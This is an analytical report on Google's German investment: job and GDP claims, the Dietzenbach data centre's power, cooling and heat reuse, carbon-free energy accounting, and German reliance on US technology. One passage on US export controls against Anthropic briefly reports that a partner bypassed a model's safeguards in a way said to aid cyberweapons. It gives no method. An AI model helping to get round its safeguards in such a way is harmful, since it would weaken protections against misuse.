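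The value added per job is high for a similar reason, as data centres need expensive machines and few people. It is €113,000 in Google's forecast, compared with about €80,000 per worker at German companies with more than 250 employees and about €47,000 at smaller ones, according to IW. In Implement's figures for 2022, workers received €290 million, or about €55,000 per job, which was just over half the value added. Most of the rest was presumably profit and wear on equipment. GDP includes profits made in Germany even when they belong to shareholders in the United States.

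### Supported, secured or created?

Google wrote in English that the programme would "support" 9,000 jobs a year. Justus said it would "secure" them, and the news agency dpa used the same word in *Google invests 5.5 billion euro in Germany* (2025). Global Construction Review's *Google plans €5.5bn infrastructure investment in Germany* described the programme as "creating" them.

The change matters because a created job is new, while a supported job is any job that the spending helps to pay for in a given year, even if the person has held it for a decade. An electrician who wires a hall in Dietzenbach and then moves on to wire a hospital has a supported job, but Google hasn't created it.

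Google's consultants, Implement Consulting Group, have themselves blurred the distinction between "supported" and "new" jobs. The English version of their 2023 study describes 5,200 jobs as "supported". The German summary, *Hauptergebnisse Für mehr Klimaschutz und einen höheren Digitalisierungsgrad in Deutschland*, lists 5,200 "new" jobs for the same year.

Adding the yearly job figures together could also count the same people more than once. If the same 9,000 people work on the programme from 2026 to 2029, that makes 9,000 jobs, not 36,000. Some of them may also have been in the 2022 total, which covered Google's existing operations as well as new construction. If the forecast also covers both, the increase since 2022 is about 3,800 jobs.

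### Jobs that last after construction

Building a data centre takes many workers for a few years, but running it takes far fewer. Neither Google nor any independent source seems to have published a staff figure for Hanau or Dietzenbach. The closest comparison is Kronstorf in Austria, where Google expects 100 direct jobs once the site is complete, and thousands more through construction, suppliers and local businesses. Google was recruiting technicians, mechanical engineers and programme managers for the site.

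This is a company promise about an unfinished site in another country. If Hanau and Dietzenbach each employed 100 people, they would account for about 2% of the 9,000 jobs. Either site may well need more, and outside firms will supply guards and maintenance workers, but the figure of 100 would have to be far too low for the data centres to be major employers.

The Munich office could provide many more permanent jobs for a much smaller share of the money. It has room for up to 2,000 people, but that is not a hiring plan, and some of the places will probably go to staff Google already has in Munich.

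### Gains for companies that use the cloud

The forecast probably leaves out the benefit to German companies of using Google's computing, which could be the largest benefit. Implement put it at about €1 billion for 2022, as much as the whole new forecast and almost twice the gross effect of building and running the sites. Companies that rent computing power can develop products faster, analyse more data and spend less on their own machines.

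The estimate is generous to Google. Implement deducted two-thirds from the effects of construction and operation but nothing from the productivity gain, although many customers could have rented similar services from Amazon or Microsoft, or used Google's data centres in other countries. The fair measure of a site in Hesse is how much more German companies do with the cloud because it is nearby, but nobody seems to have estimated this.

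### Where the €440 billion comes from

When the Berlin centre opened, Berlinboxx reported a far larger estimate: generative AI could add up to €440 billion a year to the German economy by 2034. Invest in Berlin linked the estimate to the centre. The figure is more than 400 times Google's forecast for its own investment, but it covers generative AI in general, not just Google's spending.

The estimate comes from IW Consult, a subsidiary of the German Economic Institute (IW), an employer-funded research institute in Cologne. Google paid for the work. In a letter in the Bundestag's lobby register, Google says that it commissioned the original 2023 study and that the €440 billion figure comes from an extension published in February 2026. IW states that its analysis and conclusions are independent of Google.

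The original study estimated the potential at €330 billion. Public First, a British consultancy, started from Goldman Sachs's list of the kinds of tasks that generative AI could automate. It then estimated how much more productive German workers could become, and found that the average employee could save 100 hours a year, or about two hours a week. IW also surveyed 2,068 companies and 1,012 members of the public in June and July 2023 to find out who was using AI and what they planned.

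In the survey, 19% of companies that used AI had increased their workforce, compared with 6% of those that didn't. This doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because successful companies have more money to try new technology, and IW found that large firms used AI far more often than small ones.

The extension added €110 billion for innovation. Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a summary by the federal government's technology programme, attributes the €330 billion to higher productivity in companies, factories and public offices. According to the summary, the €110 billion depends on Germany building its own AI industry, with infrastructure and products, and on the use of AI in research and development. A German firm that rents Gemini could contribute to the productivity gains but does much less for the innovation gains.

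The same summary gives the €440 billion as the potential for the year 2034, not a total for the years up to then. It also lists an estimate of €53 billion for 2032, but that is the expected size of the German AI market, or what customers will spend on AI. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be treated as the ends of one range.

The €330 billion also depends on how quickly companies take up AI. IW's estimate holds only if more than half of them use it, and about 17% did at the time. Google's *Wachstum schaffen mit KI* cites a later calculation by IW Consult that a five-year delay in the deep use of generative AI would cut the potential for 2034 from €330 billion to €80 billion.

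Companies have since adopted AI quickly, and the condition is now met, at least as measured by the share of companies using it. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) puts that share at 57%, almost three times as high as two years earlier. *KI in Unternehmen* (Engels and Scheufen, 2026) found that six in ten industrial companies and related service firms use AI, up from just under four in ten in 2024.

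Companies' use of AI is often shallow, though. Nine in ten told Bitkom that they were only at the beginning with AI, and Engels and Scheufen found that many had only free tools. A company counts as a user if an employee occasionally asks a free chatbot to improve an email, but that won't save the employee 100 hours a year. On the other hand, the estimate uses a list of tasks from 2023, and AI can now do far more of them. The eventual gain could be well below €440 billion or above it.

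The €440 billion estimate covers AI from every supplier. If an insurer in Cologne saves time with AI, the gain counts equally whether it uses Gemini running in Hanau, a model from OpenAI or a free Chinese model on its own servers. Google's investment could still influence the result a little if nearby data centres or training persuade companies to adopt AI sooner.

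## What is being built at Dietzenbach, and what will it use?

Google is building a data centre on a commercial estate in Dietzenbach, a town south of Frankfurt, and plans to start up the first part in 2027. It has not said how much electricity the site will use, but the permit for the emergency generators allows a rough estimate. The generators could power data halls drawing up to about 66 megawatts, including cooling.

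### The site and the permit holder

On 23 June 2026, the Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, the regional authority for southern Hesse, issued the permit for a data centre called DC1A at Assar-Gabrielsson-Straße 18 (*Genehmigungsbescheid Rechenzentrum Redtec Computing Dietzenbach*, 2026). The applicant is Redtec Computing GmbH, and the permit's description of the applicant doesn't mention Google.

Redtec almost certainly acts for Google. It shares its address, ABC-Straße 19 in Hamburg, with Google's German headquarters. A trade directory entry, Baxtel's *Google*, directly links the two companies and describes DC1A as the first building of Google's Dietzenbach site. According to Baxtel, Google bought the plot of about 5.8 hectares in 2021.

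The site was once a sand pit, which had been filled in by 1940. From 1955 until the early 1980s, two companies in turn made sand-lime bricks there. Surveys found rubble, scrap metal, some asbestos and patches of oil in the ground. After the factory was demolished, grass and brambles spread over much of the plot and sand lizards moved in. Redtec has to move the lizards to a prepared area on the site. The authority did not regard the new buildings as a serious loss of soil, because earlier users had already damaged it.

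DC1A has three server buildings, called A, B and C, and an office building. The nearest homes are about 40 metres from the edge of the plot.

Several companies are building data centres in Dietzenbach, and they are easy to confuse. World Construction Network describes a campus that was announced in late 2022 and has been under construction since the second quarter of 2024. This campus probably belongs to EdgeConneX, an American data centre company. It has 42 generators on 3.6 hectares, while Google's has 38 on a larger plot. Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Genehmigungsbescheid Rechenzentrum EdgeConneX Dietzenbach* (2024) also approved EdgeConneX's generators in May 2024, which fits the start of construction. The campus's announcement and construction dates are therefore not evidence of when Google's project began. Google had still chosen Dietzenbach well before its November 2025 announcement,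 since Redtec applied for building permission in March 2024.

### Will the first module open in 2027?

The district of Offenbach granted building permission on 7 November 2025, four days before Google's press conference. According to heise online, Marianne Janik, who runs Google Cloud in northern Europe, said at the press conference that the first module would start operating in 2027. Dietzenbach's mayor, Dieter Lang, expected the whole project to be finished that year. Google didn't define "module", but it could mean one of the three server buildings.

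The generators are on a later schedule than the buildings. Redtec had asked to start installing them before getting the permit, but withdrew the request on 18 June 2026, five days before the authority granted the permit. Nobody objected during the public consultation. Opponents could go to court until 27 August, according to the official notice of the permit, Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt's *Bekanntmachung über die Erteilung einer Genehmigung nach dem Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz* (2026). Once the permit is final, Redtec has one year to start building the generator plant and three years to start operating it, and can ask for more time.

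A start in 2027 is therefore possible but leaves little room for delay. Baxtel lists the site as "planned" and gives 2028 as the year. Both dates could be right if one building opens in 2027 and the others open later.

### How much power could it draw?

The best public evidence of the site's size comes from its diesel emergency generators. *Data Centre Consenting in Germany*, by the law firm CMS, explains that under German law a data centre itself needs no emission-control permit, but the emergency generators of a large one may. The authority therefore had to examine the generators in detail, but not the servers' electricity use.

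The Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt approved 38 generators with a combined fuel heat input of 230 megawatts, the rate at which the engines use energy from diesel at full power. They lose much of that energy as heat, so their electrical output is far lower.

The calculation takes three steps:

1. The data halls have 36 generators, each with a fuel heat input of 6.1 megawatts. Two smaller ones, at 5.1 megawatts each, supply the network equipment. Together they come to 229.8 megawatts, which matches the figure in the permit.
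2. Large diesel generators typically turn about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. At that rate, each data hall generator produces about 2.4 megawatts and all 38 together about 92.
3. Google can't use all of this at once. The data hall generators work in nine groups of four, and any three in a group must be able to carry its load if the fourth fails. Only 27 of the 36 count, and they produce about 66 megawatts.

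The permit doesn't give the electrical output, so the 40% efficiency is an assumption. An efficiency of 38% to 43% would give 63 to 71 megawatts.

The data halls could draw at most 66 megawatts during a power cut, but their everyday use could be well below that. Operators fill a new data centre with servers over months or years, the servers rarely all work at full power together, and engineers tend to choose generators with some capacity to spare. Everyday use could also be higher than 66 megawatts if Google leaves some equipment without a backup, such as computers that can pause their work during a power cut.

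If the data halls drew 66 megawatts all year, they would use about 580 gigawatt-hours. At half that load, they would use about 290. Greenpeace compares a 100-megawatt data centre to a city of around 300,000 households, so 66 megawatts would correspond to about 200,000 households. Nobody has published a forecast, so the estimates of water and heat below assume half load for convenience.

Greenpeace also lists Dietzenbach among projects with a connected load above 100 megawatts. The connected load is the most power a site may draw from the grid, and companies often reserve more than their first buildings need. The name DC1A is consistent with further buildings. Baxtel says that most of Google's €5.5 billion is meant for Dietzenbach. At the cost per megawatt of Google's American sites, 66 megawatts would cost only about €2 billion, so the larger sum would be easier to explain if more buildings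 followed.

A large grid connection is valuable in this region. AlgorithmWatch's *Germany’s Data Center Boom is Pushing the Power Grid to its Limits* reports that demand already exceeds the available capacity in the area of NRM, the grid company of the Frankfurt utility Mainova. Lang said Dietzenbach had nine 110-kilovolt lines reserved for data centre operators, but didn't say how many were for Google.

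### What the neighbours will notice of the generators

The permit allows 481 hours of emergency running a year, or about 20 days, but the generators are not expected to run that long. According to the permit, power cuts on Hesse's low- and medium-voltage grid lasted between 7 and 12 minutes a year from 2008 to 2020. The permit has no exact figures for the high-voltage grid, but the authority considers long failures unlikely there too.

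The 481 hours are how long consultants from TÜV Rheinland calculated that all the engines could run before they broke an air pollution limit. The authority names short-term levels of nitrogen dioxide as the deciding limit in one passage, and the nitrogen that would settle on a bird reserve to the east in another. The fuel tanks give a better idea of what Google is preparing for. They hold 480,000 litres of diesel, enough for a little over a day at the highest load.

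Tests will be far more common than power cuts. Redtec plans about 28 hours a year of maintenance, repair runs and emission measurements for each engine. Once a year it will also run all of a building's generators together for an hour. The monthly tests must take place on working days between 7 a.m. and 8 p.m. In normal operation, the noise stays at least 6 decibels below the legal guideline values.

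During a power cut, the noise at the nearest flats could reach 66 decibels, clearly above the guideline for a residential or mixed area. The authority accepted this because power cuts are short and rare, and because the level is below the 70 decibels it allows in industrial areas. It also accepted chimneys of 26 metres, although the standard formula gave 65 metres, because the engines would run for only a few hours a year. The engines have catalysts to remove nitrogen oxides, but no soot filters.

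### Cooling with air instead of water

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. Many data centres do this by evaporating water, which carries away a lot of heat, as sweat does from skin. The operator then has to replace the evaporated water.

Google plans to cool the Dietzenbach data centre with dry air. In a typical system of this kind, liquid in closed pipes carries heat from the servers to coolers on the roof, where fans blow outside air across the pipes, and the liquid then returns to the servers. The permit mentions coolers on the roofs of the halls, but the authority did not assess them because they serve the data centre and not the generators. The permit also says the site will produce no commercial waste water of the kinds listed in Germany's waste water ordinance. Those kinds include water from cooling systems, so this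 is consistent with Google's plan to use dry air.

The water saving could be large. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres of water. If DC1A used 290 gigawatt-hours a year and removed all its heat this way, it would need about 435,000 cubic metres of water, roughly what 9,500 people use at home. A real system would need less, since cold air can remove much of the heat in a German winter. Google hasn't published its own estimate for Dietzenbach.

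Dry cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling. Air carries heat away less well than evaporating water, so the fans must work harder. Hot days are the main difficulty. When it is 35 degrees and fairly dry outside, evaporation can cool water to about 25 degrees, while a dry cooler can't go below 35. If the servers need cooler air than that, refrigeration machines have to provide the extra cooling, using roughly one unit of electricity to move four units of heat. At an average load of 33 megawatts, the machines could need another 8 megawatts. Over 500 hot hours a year, this would add only 1% to 2% to the site's consumption, but the extra demand would be concentrated on days when other buildings also need cooling.

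heise online quotes Google as saying that its technology consumes "84 percent less energy than an average data center". This almost certainly refers only to the energy used for cooling and other overheads. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total electricity use divided by the amount its computers use. Baxtel gives 1.09 for Dietzenbach, which is also Google's worldwide average and may not be a design figure for this site. A commonly quoted average for the industry is 1.56. For every 100 units that go to the computers, an average data centre needs another 56, and Google needs 9. That is 84% less overhead, but the total falls only from 156 to 109, or by 30%.

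### Heat for 2,000 households

The local heating company, Energieversorgung Offenbach (EVO), will take some of the heat from the servers. Google Cloud says this will allow EVO to supply more than 2,000 households. The project is Google's first of this kind in Germany and follows a pilot in Finland.

Heat from servers is usually too cool for an ordinary heating network. It leaves the building at perhaps 30 to 40 degrees, and many networks need 70 or more. An electric heat pump can take heat from the warm liquid and deliver it at a higher temperature. EVO then sends the hot water to people's homes, and the cooled water returns to be reheated. Neither Google nor heise online says who will pay for the heat pumps or what EVO will pay for the heat.

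Google has not said how much heat it will deliver, but the number of households allows an estimate. If each needs between 10 and 15 megawatt-hours a year for heating and hot water, 2,000 of them need 20 to 30 gigawatt-hours. The share of the servers' heat depends on how busy the site is:

| Average load of DC1A | Heat produced in a year | Share that 2,000 households would use |
|---|---|---|
| 11 megawatts (one building, half full) | 96 gigawatt-hours | 21–31% |
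| 33 megawatts (all three, half full) | 289 gigawatt-hours | 7–10% |
| 66 megawatts (all three, full) | 578 gigawatt-hours | 3–5% |

The true shares would be somewhat lower, because part of the heat delivered to the homes comes from the electricity that runs the heat pumps. Most of the demand for heat also falls in winter, while the servers give off heat all year. In summer, people need heat for little more than hot water, so the roof coolers will have to remove nearly all of the servers' heat.

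If the heat replaces gas, 2,000 homes will still burn much less gas, whatever happens to the rest of the heat. But as Google fills the buildings with servers, the share of the heat being used will shrink unless EVO connects more customers.

The share could also matter legally. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, in its original 2023 version, requires data centres that open from July 2026 to reuse at least 10% of their energy. This rises to 15% for those that open from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. There are exceptions, for example if no nearby heating network will take the heat. By these estimates, heating 2,000 households would meet the requirement for one half-full building but not for all three.

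### When is electricity carbon-free?

Google says it has matched 100% of its electricity use with renewable energy every year since 2017. To do this, it adds up the electricity it uses worldwide each year and buys at least as much from wind and solar farms, even if they produce it in another country or at another time of day.

Hourly matching is much stricter. It counts clean electricity only if a plant on the same grid generates it in the hour when the data centre uses power. An invented day shows the difference, with all figures in megawatt-hours:

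| Part of the day | Data centre uses | Clean power under contract | Matched at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Morning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Midday | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Evening | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Whole day | 400 | 400 | 300 |

Over the whole day, the company bought as much clean power as it used, so it can report 100%. But clean power matched only 300 of the 400 megawatt-hours, or 75%, at the time of use. The midday surplus went to other customers, and in the evening and at night the data centre used whatever the grid supplied.

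Google's method also gives it credit for clean power that is already on the grid. In the example, the contracts fall short by 100 megawatt-hours. If half the grid's electricity was carbon-free during those hours, Google would count another 50 megawatt-hours and report about 88%. Google could therefore score 85% while buying less than 85% of its electricity from clean sources. The score also rises when Germany builds more wind and solar farms.

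The contract with Engie is meant to fill the gaps. Google will buy power from new wind and solar farms on land and from Borkum Riffgrund 3, a wind farm in the North Sea. Batteries and hydroelectric storage will store some of the surplus for hours when there is too little. Wind can supply power at night, when solar can't, but a windless week in winter is still a problem because batteries normally store enough for hours rather than days.

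### From 68% to 85%?

Google expects its German operations to run on about 85% carbon-free energy in 2026. The share was 68% in 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems. Julian Bothe, who works on AI and climate protection there, said the rest came from fossil fuels, heise online reported. The 68% probably comes from Google's own published percentages, since Google doesn't release the data outsiders would need to calculate it.

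The two figures are compatible because one is a result and the other is a forecast for two years later, after the Engie contract has grown. Google Cloud warns in a footnote that the actual share could change with the weather, construction delays, cancelled projects or a different level of consumption. The result for 2026 will be available only after the year ends.

Even if Google reaches 85% in 2026, that figure won't include Dietzenbach, which won't be running yet. When it opens, Google's consumption in Germany will rise, and the share will fall unless the supply of clean power grows as well. Google aims to use carbon-free energy around the clock on every grid by 2030, so it has about three years after the planned opening to reach that goal.

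The carbon-free percentage can also rise without any fall in emissions. Suppose Google used 100 units of electricity in 2024, 68% of it carbon-free, and later used 200 units, 85% of it carbon-free. The amount that was not carbon-free would only fall from 32 units to 30. Outsiders need to know how much electricity Google uses to tell whether this is happening.

### The dispute over disclosure

Bothe's main complaint is that Google doesn't publish this total for Germany. He also said that Google appeared to be breaking the Energy Efficiency Act, which requires operators to publish the energy consumption of their own data centres. heise online's report includes no reply from Google to this accusation and no confirmation of it by an authority.

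Any figure for Google's own buildings may also omit some of its electricity use. The company rents space in other operators' data centres, and Bothe said the electricity it uses there is unknown too. This matters in Germany because Google has no data centre of its own in its Berlin-Brandenburg cloud region.

In its submission to the digital ministry in September 2025, Google wrote that individual operators were responsible for transparency about their projects and that local worries about land, water and energy were legitimate. It also said that a good German data centre in 2030 would run on carbon-free energy around the clock and heat nearby homes or businesses. The plans for Dietzenbach follow this model, but without figures for electricity, water and heat, residents can't check how closely.

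Some or all of the 2023 Act may no longer apply when the first module opens. In November 2025 Bothe said the federal government wanted to effectively abolish it, and called this a "fatal signal". If the government drops the duty to publish, Google could legally withhold the figures. If it drops the minimum for reused heat, the agreement with EVO will depend only on what the two companies want.

### Greenpeace puts Dietzenbach 24th out of 33

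In November 2026 Greenpeace published a ranking of 33 large data centres that companies are planning or building in Germany. *Rechenzentren im Greenpeace-Check* (Kuhn and Vargas, 2026) uses twelve indicators in four categories, based on information available up to 31 October. Each category gets a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The environmental score makes up half the total, and the other three make up a sixth each.

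Dietzenbach came 24th with a total of 3.8. Its scores were:

- 3.4 for the environment
- 3.0 for social effects
- 4.7 for governance, which covers matters such as disclosure and public participation
- 5.0 for political effects

The total is correct, since half of 3.4 is 1.7 and a sixth of the sum of the other three scores is about 2.1. That total puts Dietzenbach among 16 projects with "serious defects". Greenpeace wants companies to stop such projects until they fundamentally improve the plans. Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

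Dietzenbach's environmental score of 3.4 is the median, with 14 projects ahead of it and 16 behind. Kuhn and Vargas gave most weight in this category to renewable energy and to water use in regions where water is scarce, so dry cooling should have helped Google if they counted it.

The political score is harder to interpret. All nine Amazon, Microsoft and Google projects got 5.0, and no others did. Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, got 2.0 for both of its projects. At least four of the five projects with 4.0 belong to American companies (QTS, Vantage, EdgeConneX and SDC Capital Partners). Most of the others got 3.5. The score thus seems to depend mainly on who owns a data centre, and probably reflects worries about the power of big technology companies and reliance on the United States. Those worries are reasonable, but they aren't about how Google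 builds or runs the site. The same building would presumably score much better if Schwarz Digits owned it.

Without the political score, Dietzenbach would rise to about 17th place with a total of 3.6, still just inside the group with serious defects. Ownership therefore explains part of its low rank but not its place in that group.

Dietzenbach's governance score hurts its total more than its environmental score does. It got 4.7 for governance, against an average of about 4.0, and only four projects did worse. Greenpeace couldn't name the company behind three of those. Google could improve this score without changing the building, by publishing the expected electricity and water use and the amount of heat for EVO, and by giving residents a say. With the best governance score in the ranking, 2.3, Dietzenbach's total would be 3.4, enough to move it up a group.

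## Why was the centre welcomed while fears of reliance on US technology grew?

German ministers welcomed the AI Center Berlin because they wanted investment, and they believed Germany could accept Google's money and still develop its own technology. Critics feared that each new American site would make it harder to leave Google. Companies were also losing trust in the United States. Three months after the opening, the US government forced another American company to withdraw two AI models within hours.

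### What the ministers and the mayor said

At the opening, digital minister Karsten Wildberger called digital sovereignty "extremely important for Germany and Europe" but said it did not mean doing everything alone. He said Germany would continue to work in equal partnerships but also had to develop much more itself, including IT infrastructure and cloud computing (AFP, *Google opens AI center as Berlin defends US tech reliance*, Courthouse News). Wildberger was therefore welcoming Google while calling for alternatives to cloud computing, one of the main things it sells in Germany.

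Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, said the centre underlined the city's international importance in science and technology, and credited its start-ups, universities and open society. According to heise, he wants Berlin to become Europe's leading location for start-ups and sees Google as an important partner. Neither report quotes him on sovereignty.

Federal ministers had mostly talked about growth when Google announced the €5.5 billion investment in November 2025. Finance minister Lars Klingbeil said it was exactly what Germany needed and that he wanted far more private money alongside public spending. Research minister Dorothee Bär expected growth and added value. Wildberger again said that Germany should work with international technology firms while pushing its own innovation. These statements come from Google Cloud's press release, which was unlikely to include criticism, so they show only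 what the ministers were happy to say in public.

One week later, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, backed the idea of favouring European firms.

Kristina Sinemus, the Hessian minister who called Google's investment a "GDP booster", has also argued for both. In July 2026 she published the paper *Impuls zur Stärkung digitaler Souveränität in Deutschland und Europa* with Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the Bundesbank and Claudia Plattner, head of the federal cybersecurity office. They write that digital sovereignty will largely decide where value is created in future.

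### Who had doubts

AFP and heise quoted no opposition politicians in their reports on the opening. The best-known doubts came from researchers, most of whom also welcomed the investment.

Katharina Hölzle, a director at the Fraunhofer Institute in Stuttgart, told Kaufmann in November that Germany was building infrastructure that would make it "even harder for us to disengage later on". Her argument holds even if Google treats its customers well, because companies that move their software into a Google data centre have more work to do if they want to leave, and a new data centre has room for more of them. Wolfgang Eppler, the technology researcher in Karlsruhe, warned against too much dependence because an American company would store and process German data.

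Barbara Engels of the research institute IW took a position close to Wildberger's. The Local reported that she told AFP sovereignty meant "strategic capacity for action", not self-sufficiency. She said Germany had to use Google's infrastructure while developing its own capabilities. The industry association Bitkom called Google's investments a "big win" but accused the government of underestimating how much AI and computing capacity matter for sovereignty.

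European competitors and pro-European politicians were blunter after the American intervention in June 2026. Arno Schäfer, who runs the Helsinki cloud provider UpCloud, said in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026) that sovereignty was a question of business continuity, not an abstract political idea. UpCloud stands to gain if customers leave American providers, but companies do need to know what they would do if a supplier stopped serving them. Volt Europa, a political party active in several European countries, called for an open, European digital infrastructure in its *Statement on export controls for Anthropic Fable 5* (2026).

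### Trust fell, but market shares barely moved

Two Bitkom telephone surveys show how quickly the mood changed. *Europas Weg in die digitale Souveränität* (2025) covered 605 companies in September and October 2025, and *Deutsche Cloud* (2026) covered 603 between the end of March and mid-May 2026. Both samples represent companies in Germany with at least 20 employees.

| Companies that | Earlier | Later |
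|---|---|---|
| consider themselves strongly dependent on the United States | 41% (January 2025) | 51% (autumn 2025) |
| trust the United States | 51% (January 2025) | 38% (autumn 2025) |
| consider Germany too dependent on US cloud providers | 78% (2025) | 85% (spring 2026) |
| feel that US policy forces them to rethink their cloud strategy (cloud users only) | 50% (2025) | 64% (spring 2026) |
| would accept drawbacks for a cloud that keeps data in Germany and out of foreign reach | 27% (2025) | 37% (spring 2026) |

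Their actual dependence probably changed much less. According to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025), European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there, so most of the loss came years before these fears grew. A company can't replace its computer systems in nine months, so the jump from 41% to 51% probably reflects how companies saw their position more than what they bought.

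Politics explains much of the change. In the autumn survey, 79% of companies said Donald Trump's presidency had affected them negatively, and none said it had helped. Yet 52% still considered the United States a reliable partner for Germany, as did 59% of the 1,156 members of the public Bitkom also surveyed. In the public survey, 98% wanted Germany to become more independent in important digital technologies. Like Wildberger, many people evidently want American partners but less dependence on them.

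### Chips, cloud, AI models and everyday software

Germany relies on the United States in different ways, and Google's investment affects some of them much more than others.

In the autumn survey, 74% of companies imported at least some digital components, such as chips, semiconductors or sensors. Much of the reliance is on Asia. Among companies that import digital technology, 49% felt dependent on Taiwan, where factories make high-performance chips for customers including the car industry. American firms such as Nvidia design many of the most important AI chips but have them made in Taiwan.

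Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 70% of the European cloud market, according to Synergy Research Group. SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, had 2% each. Volt's statement puts the share of all foreign providers at roughly 70%, but by Synergy's count the three largest alone have that much, and all foreign providers together have about 85%. In spring 2026, 71% of companies in Germany bought cloud services from the United States, but only 8% said they would prefer an American provider. By comparison, 53% bought from German providers and 91% said they would prefer one. (Companies could name several countries.) One reason for the gap is that 43% saw no European provider equal to the American hyperscalers for their needs.

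**AI models.** Good figures on reliance on American AI models are harder to find. Bitkom found that 42% of companies used AI services from the cloud and that 69% expected to in five years, but did not break these down by the model's country of origin. *Digital Sovereignty of German Businesses* (2026), from the chambers of commerce association DIHK, found that most companies considered themselves largely or completely dependent on suppliers outside the EU for technology ranging from hardware to AI and operating systems. Models from Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company Mistral, still trail the leading American ones, according to Birchall.

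In autumn 2025, 72% of companies imported software applications and 67% imported security software such as firewalls. In the 2026 survey, 68% of companies used cloud-based office programs, and almost as many, 67%, expected to be using them in five years.

Google's investment affects them as follows:

| Reliance on | Data centres in Hesse | AI Center Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Google has to import more of them | No effect |
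| Cloud computing | More capacity for Google to sell in Germany | Courses and sales events for developers and founders |
| AI models | More capacity to run Gemini near German customers | Direct contact between Gemini's developers and possible users |
| Everyday software | Little change | Little change |

The investment is likely to matter most for Google's cloud business. When companies choose a cloud provider, 57% insist on a suitable location for the data centres and 61% on a suitable home country for the provider. A data centre in Dietzenbach can help Google meet the first requirement, but Google would still be an American company. It will probably win customers who want a German data centre and care less about who owns it.

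### The test of June 2026

The fear that Washington could switch off a service used to be mostly theoretical. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, to cut off foreign users of its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls (rules on which goods and technology may go abroad) to restrict access to an AI model.

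The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the reason. A partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's legal basis was plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

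In late June the department let trusted organisations on a list use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 1 July as the date access returned. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud and other large cloud services got Fable 5 back soon afterwards.

The suspension probably did little practical harm to most European customers. They lost the models for less than three weeks, and Anthropic had released them only days before the order, so not many companies can have come to depend on them. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a guest commentary written during the suspension, argues that other models could do most of the same work about as well. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, as did models that users can download and run on their own computers. Nobody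 seems to have published an estimate of what the suspension cost European businesses.

Cyber defence was the main exception, because the strongest models can find weaknesses in software before attackers do. The internet industry association eco warned in *Anthropic Embargo* (2026) that the suspension could harm Europe's cybersecurity. Europe had already waited longer for an earlier Mythos model, which the EU got about two months after a small group of American organisations, according to AI Frontiers.

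European executives, who had received no warning and had no means of appeal, were more worried about the precedent. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cut-off seriously until then. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory. Gabriel Attal, a candidate for the French presidency, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

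A German company would have lost Fable 5 even if the model had been running on local servers in Hanau. The order applied to people because of their nationality, wherever they were, and Anthropic carried it out by withdrawing the models altogether.

The order did not apply to Google's Gemini. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, but it could try the same method again. An executive order that month set up a review that lets developers give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that the executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless describes the result as a licensing system in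 practice. The rules are hard to assess from Europe because in mid-October the government still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with other governments.

A cloud shutdown would be far worse than the loss of an AI model. A company can often switch to another model after some testing and small changes to its software. Its cloud provider may hold its customer records, its accounts and the programs that run its warehouse, and it can't move those once the service has stopped. German companies run 47% of their applications in the cloud on average. In the autumn 2025 survey, they estimated they could survive 12 months without technology and services from the United States. That sounds plausible for new laptops but very optimistic for a cloud service a company uses every hour. Only 14% of companies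 then saw restrictions on cloud services as a danger.

### Prices and contracts

A supplier can take advantage of a dependent customer without stopping a service. It can raise the price or change the terms, and the customer may accept this because leaving costs more, a situation called lock-in.

Suppose a company pays €1 million a year for cloud services and a rival provider offers the same for €900,000. To switch, the company would have to copy its data, rewrite programs that use the first provider's tools and run both systems for a few months. If that costs €500,000, the company would need five years to recover the money, so it will probably stay. The first provider can charge about 11% more than its rival and still keep the customer.

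A Bitkom survey found that only about a third of German companies using cloud services had ever changed provider, and 59% named lock-in as an obstacle, more than any other reason. Operating costs for cloud services rose at 64% of companies in the year before the survey. Some of that increase may come from heavier use rather than higher prices, so it is weak evidence that providers are abusing their position.

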